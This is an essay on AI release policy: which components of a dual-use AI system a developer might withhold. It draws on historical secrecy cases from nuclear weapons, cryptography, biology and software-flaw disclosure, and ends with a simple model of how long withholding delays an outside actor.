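# Publishing Parts of a Dual-Use AI System While Withholding the Hardest to Reproduce

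## The parts of an AI system and the case for withholding some of them

Selective withholding is the practice of publishing some parts of an AI system and keeping others back, usually the parts that outsiders would find hardest to recreate. Developers consider it when a system is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. A model that finds flaws in software is dual-use because the software's owner can repair the flaws and an intruder can exploit them. Selective withholding is possible only because an AI system consists of components that a developer can release separately.

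According to Shevlane's 2022 doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with people in the field, AI researchers traditionally upload their code along with their papers. If rerunning the code would take weeks and thousands of dollars, colleagues generally expect them to upload the trained model too. Researchers see this as similar to a biologist sharing a lab notebook. But the upload is also a working tool that strangers can download, alter and use, and Shevlane was concerned that it spreads under rules designed for scientific knowledge.

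Four years before the thesis, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) proposed treating openness as a range, from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode, to source code with a trained model and tutorials. The less a developer shares, the more skill and computing power another person needs to reach the same capability. Some groups were already publishing code without the settings that made it work well, or leaving out one crucial step in preparing the data. The report left open how much skill and computing power each kind of shared material saves.

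### The components

In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) list 17 components and sort them into three cumulative classes. They wanted developers to release more and to stop calling a model "open source" when they had published little besides the model itself. The list is just as useful to a developer deciding what to withhold.

| Class | What it adds |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card (short descriptive summaries), optional sample outputs |
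| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, running and evaluating the model, evaluation data, supporting tools |
| I, Open Science | Research paper, datasets, code that prepares the data, weights saved partway through training, optional metadata |

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, often billions of them. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture (the design that fixes how those numbers connect) and enough computing power can run the model and change it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that customising existing weights typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new model, and that customising can include removing safeguards. Users can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do, and pass the file on after the developer has taken it down. But they cannot confirm from the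 weights alone how the developer trained the model, and the weights do not give them a procedure for training a better one.

Training data is all the material used to set the weights: the large body of text or images for the long first stage of training, the smaller sets for later adjustment, and any labels. White and colleagues call it the component that developers most often withhold. Someone with only the data can search it for bias or private information, or train another model on it, but would still need the code, settings and computing power to rebuild the original. Secrecy is one reason to keep data in-house, but Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that many collections also contain personal or copyrighted material that the developer has no right to redistribute.

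Some kinds of code are more useful to an outsider than others. Code that runs a finished model does nothing without the weights. Training code is more informative because a reader can see the method and try it on a small scale, but running it at full scale requires the training data and a very large computer.

The training recipe is the know-how around the code: the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the proportions of the data mix, the order of the training stages, and the fixes for runs that went wrong. White and colleagues do not list it as a separate component. It is scattered across the training code, the logs and the research paper, so a developer can easily publish most of a recipe and leave out the step that matters. A recipe alone cannot produce a model, but a group that already has data and computers can use it to avoid failed attempts.

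Reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some models write before an answer, are also missing from the 2024 inventory; the nearest entry is the optional one for sample outputs. Traces can't be run, but a rival developer can train a different model on a large number of them, a technique called distillation, and so acquire part of the first model's ability without having its weights. The rival still needs a reasonably capable model to start from.

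Evaluations consist of test questions, the code that administers them, and the results. Readers can learn from published results what a model can do, though without access to the model they have to take the developer's word for it. The tests work on any model. That is mostly a benefit, but a good test of a dangerous ability would also help someone trying to develop that ability measure their progress.

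Finally, documentation ranges from a page of summary statistics to a paper describing the whole method, so developers that publish a paper may disclose very different amounts of detail. White and colleagues accept a technical report that explains a model's performance and use without enough detail to reproduce it, and require a fuller research paper only for their top class.

These components overlap. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, groups them by whether they provide access to the model, help others analyse its risks, or help others replicate it. She puts training data under risk analysis but notes that nobody can replicate the same model without it. A developer who releases training data for auditing therefore also helps people trying to replicate the model.

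### Three present-day releases

Apertus 1.5, a pair of Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion weights, is almost fully released. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) define full openness along five axes: weights, data, code, recipes, and values (a published charter of principles for the models' behaviour). They released intermediate checkpoints, the training code, the evaluation software and a list of every training dataset with its version and licence. The only barrier is that users must accept a use policy on the download page. Solaiman's strict definition of a fully open system rules out even this requirement, but it hardly affects anyone's ability to rebuild the model.

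An outsider still lacks the computing power to follow the published recipe. The team trained the first Apertus generation on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) using a national supercomputer, then continued with roughly 4 trillion more for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger.

Developers more commonly release a model's weights without its data. According to Xu and colleagues, even the strongest openly released models typically come without the data, code and recipes behind them, and fully open models still trail them in capability. Users can run and modify such a model but cannot retrace how it was made. The developer also cannot take the weights back once they are released. NTIA cites Mixtral 8x7B, whose weights Mistral AI distributed through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

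With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's or a partner's servers and users send requests over the internet. Xu and colleagues report that the most capable language models are hosted this way. Shevlane studied an early example, GPT-3, which OpenAI offered from 2020. OpenAI banned certain uses, such as targeted political messaging, and monitored customers' use so it could intervene. When a model runs on other people's computers, its developer can still write such bans into the licence but cannot monitor use, and NTIA notes that licence restrictions can be hard to enforce.

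### The argument for withholding selectively

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case runs roughly as follows.

1. The misuse in question requires a working system. Knowing that one exists, or how it works in outline, is not enough.
2. Some components are the bottleneck to building a working system. A person who has all the others still faces long and expensive work.
3. The remaining components carry most of the scientific value of publication.
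4. So a developer who keeps only the bottleneck components prevents or delays much of the misuse and gives up little of the scientific value.

The claim about working systems seems right for most of the harms under discussion, with two qualifications. People can use a hosted model without having any of its parts, so withholding the weights only helps if the host also controls what people do with the service. A paper can also make a working system easier for everyone to build, for instance by explaining how to train one at a tenth of the cost.

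Which component is the bottleneck depends heavily on who is building the system, and also on what is already public. A company with its own data centre may lack only the recipe, while a lone individual cannot get enough computing power. The developer of an open-weight model may withhold data and know-how that would take outsiders years to recreate, but someone who wants to misuse that model doesn't need them. Withholding them may slow the construction of the next model, but it does not prevent misuse of the one already released. A component is therefore worth withholding only if it is hard to reproduce and a misuser would still need it, given everything else available.

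The claim about scientific value is, I think it is fair to say, the most doubtful of the three.

On White and colleagues' scale, a developer who published everything except the final weights would qualify for no class, whereas one who withheld the datasets could still reach Class II. The scale measures completeness, not scientific worth, but scientists do have reason to want the weights. Shevlane remarks that the best description of a model is the model itself, and other scientists need it to check that it performs as its makers claim. Researchers can still use the methods and ideas fairly well without the weights, but research into the particular model, such as why it fails or whether its safeguards hold, suffers much more. Brundage and colleagues conceded more generally that sharing less slows research and obstructs legitimate uses.

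### Reproducing and copying

The argument also assumes that outsiders can get the withheld component only by reproducing it, which means recreating it through their own research, data collection or training. Someone who copies the component instead, by obtaining the developer's version through theft, a leak or a download, skips that work.

Retraining may also produce a different model. Hatta lists seven things that jointly determine a trained model: the code, the data, the hyperparameters, the random numbers drawn during training, the software tools, the hardware, and the resulting weights. He argues that even a complete Class I release does not guarantee that someone who repeats the training will get identical weights. This matters a great deal for his purpose, which is verifying that a model came from its stated sources, but much less for preventing misuse, because a misuser needs only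 a roughly equivalent model.

Of all the parts of an AI system, weights have the widest gap between the difficulty of reproducing them and the difficulty of copying them. Shevlane cites one estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3 cost around $5 million, which limited the number of groups able to replicate it. OpenAI's control depended on being, for a time, the only organisation that had the model. But trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who obtains the file has the model without having to train it. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, began in 2022 by offering hosted access and planned to release the weights afterwards, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days.

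Model weights best fit the argument for withholding because they cost so much to recreate, but they are also among the easiest components to steal. A high training cost holds back people who would have to train the model themselves, but it doesn't stop a thief and probably makes theft more attractive. Brundage and colleagues made a similar point about code in 2018, writing that restricting its spread was unlikely to succeed fully because well-resourced actors could turn to espionage. They were more hopeful about restricting less capable actors' access, provided that developers also took other measures. For weights, even that depends on the first thief keeping the file private.

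### Safety motives and commercial motives

Companies often withhold the same components whether they fear misuse or competition. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and misuse as reasons for withholding the components that help replication, and adds consent and privacy for those that help risk analysis. GPT-3 is a case where the commercial and safety motives coincided. OpenAI had by then become a for-profit company, and the hosted service was both its first product and an experiment in controlling use. To charge for access and monitor it, OpenAI had to keep the weights from customers.

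A developer's decision to withhold its weights reveals little about its motive, but its other choices reveal more. A developer worried about competitors has reason to hide an efficient training method even when the model is harmless, and to sell access as widely as possible. If it is worried about misuse, it has reason to screen customers who want to use the riskiest functions even if it loses sales, to let independent researchers examine the model, and to release it once equally capable substitutes are freely available. These choices are only indications, since a company can have both motives.

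Brundage and colleagues warned against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than the danger requires. When they wrote, researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property. They recommended that developers publicly state their reasons for withholding, so that people outside the company could evaluate them.

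## What nuclear physics, cryptography, biology and computer security kept back

The US Army had to decide how much of the atomic bomb to describe, and cryptographers, virologists and people who find software flaws later faced similar decisions. AI developers now face one about which parts of a model to withhold. The earlier cases show which kinds of secrets lasted and how the others became public.

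### The Smyth Report

In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a history of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. It became known as the Smyth Report after Henry DeWolf Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote it and had worked on the project. Smyth warned readers that secrecy had affected both the detail and the emphasis, and that he had omitted many interesting developments.

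Smyth and the Army wanted the Smyth Report published for nearly opposite reasons. Smyth thought that citizens could not judge nuclear policy unless the country's scientists and engineers could explain the bomb to them (Wellerstein, 2012, *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*). General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the report to set the limit on what anyone could say. In his foreword, he threatened anyone who disclosed more with prosecution under the Espionage Act.

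Smyth and Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers, wrote rules for what could go in. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, reproduces them. A piece of information had to meet at least one condition in each of three pairs:

1. It was important to a reasonable understanding of the project, or it was of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists generally knew it already, or they could deduce or guess it from what they knew plus the news that the project had succeeded.
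3. It had no real bearing on the production of bombs, or a small group of competent scientists could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

The small group in the last rule meant 15 people, no more than five of them senior. This is an estimate of how hard something is to reproduce, with the team, facilities and time specified. The second rule also allows for the fact that a successful bomb discloses to other scientists that the problem has a solution. Information about the actual construction of a bomb was withheld entirely.

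Smyth's letters to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory where the bomb was designed, describe the cuts. Smyth had already left out nearly all the numerical constants. By April 1945 his superiors had decided to keep the nuclear physics and remove anything that approached ordnance, the work of turning nuclear material into a weapon. Groves also wanted to exclude the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, arguing that the average scientist could not do such work without supplies and material he had no way of getting. Smyth wrote that he was not entirely clear how to apply this criterion.

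This criterion fits the third rule, although a description that nobody can act on seems safe to print. If a college laboratory could not work out the metallurgy in a year, a foreign government that had the materials would save significant time by reading about it, while an ordinary American scientist would gain little.

The cuts left the book lopsided. It gave only two paragraphs to Hanford, the plutonium production site, which had taken a fifth of the project's resources. Chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years. Groves did ask for more individuals to be named, because he feared that scientists who felt uncredited would reveal secrets while claiming their share. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the book brilliantly misleading, because the physics was relatively simple and the difficulty lay in the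 chemistry, engineering and metallurgy. It also says that few readers noticed the omissions.

Princeton University Press's September 1945 edition of the Army's text omitted a sentence about an unforeseen problem in the Hanford reactors. The Russian translation appeared to follow the Princeton edition, but the American physicist Arnold Kramish found in 1948 that it contained the missing sentence word for word. Someone in Moscow had evidently compared the two editions, so the deletion could only have drawn attention to the sentence.

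### How long the bomb design stayed secret

The most sensitive idea that Smyth left out was implosion, the principle behind the Nagasaki bomb. Outsiders arrived at it within months. In *A tale of openness and secrecy*, Wellerstein (2012) describes how nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, four of them graduate students, held seminars on the bomb in the autumn of 1945. None had worked on the Manhattan Project or was an expert in the topic they presented. They read the published pre-war research and the Smyth Report, extrapolated where they could, and wrote a book to show that scientific secrecy was futile. One passage described implosion in simplified form.

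The authors' publisher was worried, so they agreed to send the manuscript to the War Department. Norris Bradbury, by then director of Los Alamos, advised the government to say nothing, because it could not tell the authors which sentences to delete without confirming that those sentences were right. Groves insisted on removing the section. According to the officer who negotiated with the authors, the War Department preferred that potential enemies work the idea out for themselves instead of finding it in American literature, so its aim was only to delay them. The authors gave in. The book came out in late 1948 without the passage, and hardly anyone read it.

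How much this episode proves depends on whether the group worked alone. William Parsons, who had led ordnance engineering at Los Alamos, suspected that its members had tested their guesses in conversation with former project physicists. William Stephens, the group's leader, answered similar accusations by saying that one supposedly secret figure came from the *New York Times* and that "implosion" was in the dictionary. Even if Stephens was right, the group had only named a possible method and had not shown that it would work, which Los Alamos itself doubted until the first test.

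The US government declassified implosion in 1951 for use as evidence in the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. The Soviet Union had already used the method in its first bomb. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) records that this bomb exploded in August 1949, four years after the first American one. American officials, scientists and intelligence analysts had expected a Soviet bomb no earlier than 1953, according to Houghton's thesis on American atomic intelligence.

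Soviet designers did not have to work out the design themselves, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given them a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945, before the first test. In the terms used earlier, they copied what the Pennsylvania group had partly reproduced, and careful editing of the Smyth Report could not have prevented that.

The scientists who designed the declassification system did not expect secrecy to last. In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to chair a committee on what to release, whose members included Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. They told Groves that concealing scientific information could not help national security in the long term. According to Quist, they accepted that close control made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that it would weaken the country disastrously in perhaps twenty. They also recommended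 against circulating their full list of what was secret and what was not, because the list gave an overall picture of the project.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts had begun to worry about the "Nth country", the next one to develop them. The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory ran an experiment to find out how far such a country could get without access to secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, has posted the files in redacted form.

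In spring 1964 Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers and ask for technical support. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a weapons designer's raised eyebrow could have revealed that they were on the right track.

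The work took about three person-years. They chose a plutonium implosion weapon, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and acknowledged that they could have finished a simpler uranium design much sooner. They finished their final draft in December 1966, and the laboratory staged a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson later recalled being told that the weapon's explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. The report apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device.

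By the mid-1960s, two or three able people could work out the withheld design. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they knew that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors. That research had accumulated without anyone leaking a weapon design. A secret can therefore become easier to rediscover as related fields publish, even if no one reveals it.

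The result covers only weapon design by able physicists. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, did not think just any three physicists could have done it, and these three ranked in the top quarter of American doctoral physicists. They also built nothing, and the experiment assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and a supply of plutonium. A supporting estimate put the cost of a typical plutonium complex at $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run it with several hundred employees, which is far more than three physicists' salaries.

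Control of nuclear weapons depends heavily on control of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that a bomb consumes. Governments can count and guard this material, and international inspectors can check the count. The National Security Archive still calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to proliferation. In the 1970s college students, most famously John Aristotle Phillips of Princeton, made the same point by designing weapons from published information to argue for stronger safeguards on the material.

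Governments have still kept protecting designs. Energy Department reviewers removed the experimenters' bibliography from the released report, although every document it listed was public. A list of the useful public documents saves the next reader much of the search.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Many people after the war believed that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper, but Frank said in his briefings that most technical people would find the transfer of understanding much more difficult. Sociologists later developed this into a general argument about tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives the usual definitions. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store it, copy it and pass it on in documents. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words and perhaps cannot be, like knowing how to ride a bicycle.

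In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that weapons design depends crucially on tacit knowledge, the skills people acquire by practice or from other practitioners. In their view, a published design conveys only explicit knowledge, so anyone building a working weapon from it must redo much of the original learning. If the existing designers retired without training successors, they argued, later governments would have to do something close to inventing the bomb again.

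*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises the evidence, which is mostly historical, for newspaper readers. The Manhattan Project's physicists had expected design to be easy once they had the fissile material, but Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description of the American bomb, excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain also took longer, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

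The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four years include both the time spent acquiring skill and the time spent producing plutonium for the first time, in an economy wrecked by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention the plutonium effort, but the comparison doesn't separate the two.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, describes a clearer case, in which neither secrecy nor lack of material was the obstacle. When the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, as well as American material and money. Their first two tests still failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing. But Dennis adds that the new laboratory was deliberately trying unfamiliar designs and materials, so inexperience was not the only cause.

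The Nth Country Experiment is the obvious counterexample to the argument that building nuclear weapons takes a long apprenticeship, since newcomers with no weapons experience produced a credible design from written sources. Defenders can fairly answer that designing a weapon is different from building one, but they must then accept that the design stage, at least, needs less apprenticeship than the argument suggests. MacKenzie and Spinardi also allowed that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and thought that South Africa had to some extent done so. The skill that takes years to learn matters most for advanced, reliable weapons.

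Dennis adds that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit. Early users of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine, and a laboratory now needs only someone trained to operate it. Estimates of how long missing know-how will hold people back therefore need updating as tools improve.

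Overall, he judges that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but makes it slower, more expensive and more prone to early failures. That seems about right for the nuclear cases. It also explains why Groves's cuts were sensible even though they could not last. Groves removed the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, where practical skill mattered most, and published the physics, which competent outsiders could recover from books.

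### A cipher with unexplained tables

Cryptographers have a much older doctrine about what to keep secret. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist teaching in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire*, in which he listed requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, a short piece of information that the correspondents share, has to stay secret. The reason is practical, since an army can easily change a lost key but would have to replace every copy of a secret machine if the enemy captured one.

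The complete algorithm of the American Data Encryption Standard (DES) was public, in keeping with this principle. IBM designed the cipher in the 1970s with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and the government adopted it as a standard in 1977. But IBM and the NSA broke with the principle's spirit by not explaining how they had chosen the S-boxes, the tables of numbers at the centre of the cipher. Academics suspected that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness there.

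Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general attack that compares how a cipher treats pairs of slightly different messages. It worked well against several other ciphers but surprisingly badly against DES. Even small changes to DES's tables, called S-boxes, could make it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM design team, confirmed in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* that the team had known of the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had withheld its design reasons because they would have revealed the attack, which worked on many ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

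The attack stayed secret for about sixteen years, until others rediscovered it independently. That is a long time for an idea that needs no special material and fits in a journal article. It most likely stayed secret that long because very few people outside government agencies did serious research on ciphers in the 1970s. As university cryptography grew, more people were able to find the attack.

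Secrecy did harm in the meantime. Designers elsewhere didn't know that their ciphers had to resist differential cryptanalysis, and Biham and Shamir broke some of these ciphers. Suspicion of DES also lingered for years, although its tables were sound.

Kerckhoffs would have been satisfied with the security of DES, since the cipher stayed strong after the reasons for its design became public. Its weakness was the length of its key, which was public and which critics had called too short from the start. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a DES key in under three days by trying possible keys one after another. Keeping the design reasons secret therefore protected an American advantage in breaking other people's ciphers, not the security of DES.

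His principle applies only partly to AI. Under it, a developer should not rely on the secrecy of anything that is hard to replace, and a model's weights are very hard to replace once they leak.

### Two disputes in biology

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each submitted a paper on how the bird flu virus H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both. In December it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board wanted health officials and researchers with a legitimate need to receive those details privately.

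Nobody had a system for doing that. Someone would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, send them the material and keep them from passing it on. Many of the countries with the greatest need were those where the virus was circulating. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the American board looked at revised manuscripts and reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

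The redaction therefore never took effect, though the dispute delayed publication by some months. The board reversed its position partly because the revised papers explained the risk more clearly and its members heard more about how the findings could help monitor the virus in nature. But the lack of a workable way to restrict sharing had been a problem from the beginning. Information that hundreds of public health laboratories need is nearly public already, and the board had proposed, at short notice, to keep it secret among people who had never agreed to do so. The board remained divided, with six members dissenting.

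A smaller case two years later went more smoothly. In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that a patient's bacteria produced what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and doctors treat patients with antitoxins matched to the type. The researchers found no existing antitoxin that worked adequately, so they and their colleagues published the discovery but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until a treatment was available.

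Later tests undercut the reason for withholding the sequence. Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that existing antitoxin against one of them neutralised it. The sequence has since become public. Withholding it was still reasonable on the evidence available in 2013, had little downside, and came with a condition for ending it. Its weakness was that the decision rested entirely on an early laboratory result. Other laboratories needed the strain itself to check that result, so giving it quickly to a few of them was the surest way to find out whether the sequence needed to stay secret.

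### Delayed disclosure of software flaws

People who find security flaws in software routinely agree to withhold the details for a fixed time. They tell the software's maker privately, the maker writes a patch (a corrected version that users install), and the finder then publishes the details. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has long used a default of 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team gives makers 90. The planned publication pressures makers who would otherwise leave the flaw alone, and it teaches other engineers to avoid the same error.

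How long should the delay be? Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled the question in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In simplified form, a public-interest body first sets a disclosure date *T*, and the maker then chooses the time *t* at which to release a patch. Patching quickly is expensive, so the maker's cost *C(t)* falls as *t* grows. Users' losses from attacks, *L(t, T)*, grow the longer they go without a patch, and grow much faster once the details are public. Society would like to minimise the total,

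*C(t) + L(t, T)*.

The maker bears only a fraction *k* of its customers' losses, with *k* less than 1, and so minimises

*C(t) + k·L(t, T)*.

The maker typically patches later than is best for society because it gives users' losses too little weight. An earlier *T* makes delay more costly for the maker, so it patches sooner. But if *T* comes before the patch, attackers get the details while users are still unprotected. The best *T* balances these effects and is usually earlier than the maker would like. The paper also finds that a longer delay does not always produce a better patch, and that the deadline can be shorter when users can protect themselves before the patch arrives.

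The model depends on a patch being possible, and it justifies neither immediate publication nor indefinite secrecy. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite this practice as a reason to think that delay can make a substantial difference if it gives people time to build defences. They also note the sceptic's objection that another group may well develop and release the same thing anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe considered whether AI has anything like a patch when they compared it with computer security.

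In 2017 researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, showed a practical attack on SHA-1, an ageing method of producing digital fingerprints for files. They announced the result at once but held back the code for 90 days. The remedy was to stop using SHA-1, and safer replacements had existed for years, so the delay mainly served to push the remaining users to switch.

AI systems that find flaws make it harder to choose a disclosure deadline. Private reporting works best when an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaw during the delay. If many people can run similar tools on the same software, an attacker is more likely to find it, which in the model favors an earlier *T*. But the same tools also produce more reports than maintainers can handle, which slows patching and favors a later one. No single deadline solves both problems. A maker could spend more on repairs, but much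 widely used software depends on a few volunteers.

At the end of January 2026, for example, the maintainers of curl, whose software transfers data in a vast number of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. A stream of poor reports, many of them evidently written with AI, had used up the time they needed for real ones. Useful reports also strain the system in large numbers, because a person still has to check each flaw and test each repair. Patches add to the pressure, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed, and AI tools make that comparison faster. Releasing a patch therefore exposes users until they install it.

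### What made withholding last

The cases are easier to compare side by side.

| Case | Published | Withheld, and why | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth Report, 1945 | Much of the nuclear physics, an outline history | Ordnance, metallurgy, much chemistry, which would save a rival time | Implosion officially secret until 1951 | Espionage before publication; partial rediscovery within months; the Soviet bomb |
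| Nuclear weapons since the 1960s | Enough science for able physicists to produce a design | Fissile material, which every weapon needs; design details | Material still under control, though more states have acquired it | States produced their own |
| DES, 1970s | The complete algorithm | Reasons for the S-boxes, which would reveal an attack on other ciphers | About 16 years | Academic rediscovery |
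| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Eventually everything | Details needed to repeat the work, for fear of misuse | Some months | The advisory board reversed itself; nobody had a channel for restricted sharing |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | The discovery | Genetic sequence, for lack of a known antitoxin | A year or two | Existing antitoxin worked |
| Software flaws | Everything, after a delay | Details of the flaw, until users can patch | Usually weeks or months | A patch or a deadline |

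Control has lasted longest where misuse requires a scarce physical input. Producing plutonium takes an industrial complex. That barrier is strong against small groups but much weaker against governments, several of which have built the complex. The barrier also let scientists publish a great deal about fission, because readers would still need the plutonium. Computing power is a comparable barrier to training a large AI model, but not to copying one, because a trained model, unlike plutonium, can be sent as a file.

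How long a withheld idea stays secret seems to depend more on how many people could rediscover it than on how clever it is. Differential cryptanalysis stayed hidden while few outsiders worked on ciphers. Implosion was harder to achieve but easier to think of, and in 1945 many physicists already knew the pre-war literature and had just learned that a bomb was possible. The number of potential rediscoverers can also grow. It grew for ciphers as universities took up cryptography, and AI tools are now increasing it for software flaws.

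When a remedy is under way, the purpose of withholding is to allow time to finish it. The people who withheld the toxin sequence or an unpatched flaw needed secrecy only until a treatment or repair was found, and they could say in advance what would end it. The H5N1 board asked for restricted access with no comparable end point, which made its proposal harder to carry out and to defend.

These few cases are a biased sample. Historians can write about the DES tables because Coppersmith explained them, and secrets that have never come out cannot appear in the table of cases. The sixteen years therefore don't show how long a typical secret lasts. The causes of failure are better evidence, and they ranged from a spy to a rival discoverer to users who could not do without the information.

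## Estimating how hard each part is to reproduce

Like Smyth and Tolman with the bomb, an AI developer deciding what to withhold needs an estimate that specifies the team, its facilities and the time allowed. A rival company might rewrite the training code for a large model in two weeks, while a volunteer group might need several months. These estimates matter little if someone can steal the finished weights sooner.

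### From missing parts to a delay

The estimate takes six steps.

1. Name the actor and list what it already has: staff, money, computing power, data, and everything that is public.
2. Decide what would be good enough for that actor's purpose.
3. List the parts it still lacks.
4. Estimate the time, money and skill that each missing part requires.
5. Note which parts the actor can pursue in parallel and which have to wait for others.
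6. Compare the total with the fastest other way of getting the same capability.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of release decisions, measures delay as the time until an actor can use an "adequate" substitute for a specified capability. A substitute may be adequate for finding flaws in software but not for carrying out a whole intrusion, so withholding one model can delay these two capabilities by quite different amounts of time.

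The delay *D* for the named actor is the time its fastest route takes:

*D* = min(*R*, *L*, *Q*, *S*)

Here *R* is the time to reproduce the system independently, *L* the time until a theft or leak, *Q* the time to distil the model from its outputs, and *S* the time until someone else offers an adequate substitute. Within *R*, parts pursued in parallel count by the longest of them, and successive steps add up. If training can begin only when both code and data are ready, then

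*R* = max(*code*, *data*) + *training*.

Money and skill enter the formula as time. An actor that cannot afford a training run has to raise the money or wait until the run gets cheaper, and one without experience loses months to failed runs. If an actor can never get what it needs, *R* is effectively infinite and only the other routes matter.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a developer could withhold a model, its training code and its data. A capable outside group would need two months to write the code and one month to collect the data, and could do both at once. Training would then take five months.

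| Withheld | Time to reproduce | Delay if a substitute arrives after 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and data | max(2, 1) + 5 = 7 months | 4 months |
| Weights and code | 2 + 5 = 7 months | 4 months |
| Weights and data | 1 + 5 = 6 months | 4 months |
| Weights only | 5 months | 4 months |

If no substitute is available, withholding everything delays the group by seven months, and withholding only the weights delays it by five. Withholding the data adds no delay as long as the code stays secret, because the group would finish collecting data while still writing code. The developer could therefore publish the data and still delay the group by seven months.

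If another company releases an equally good model after four months, the delay is four months in every row. Withholding the code and data then adds no delay, but researchers still have to do without them. If someone steals the weights after one month, the thief's delay is one month, whichever row the developer chose.

These times are guesses, of course, and treating them as fixed numbers tends to make the delay look too long. Suppose that three independent routes would each take an actor 12 months on average. Comparing the averages gives a delay of 12 months. But the actor needs only one route to succeed, and one of the three will probably finish early. Commey gives each route a constant rate of success, λ, so that the rates add and the average wait for the first success is

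1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃).

If each of three routes has a rate of 1/12 per month, the average wait for the first to succeed is four months. This model overstates how much additional routes shorten the wait, because it allows a route that requires five months of training to succeed in the first week. It also assumes that the routes are independent, whereas a detailed research paper would speed up both the actor's own attempt and a competitor's substitute. Still, a developer that has identified several plausible routes should usually expect a shorter delay than the shortest average for any single route.

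### The models that followed GPT-3

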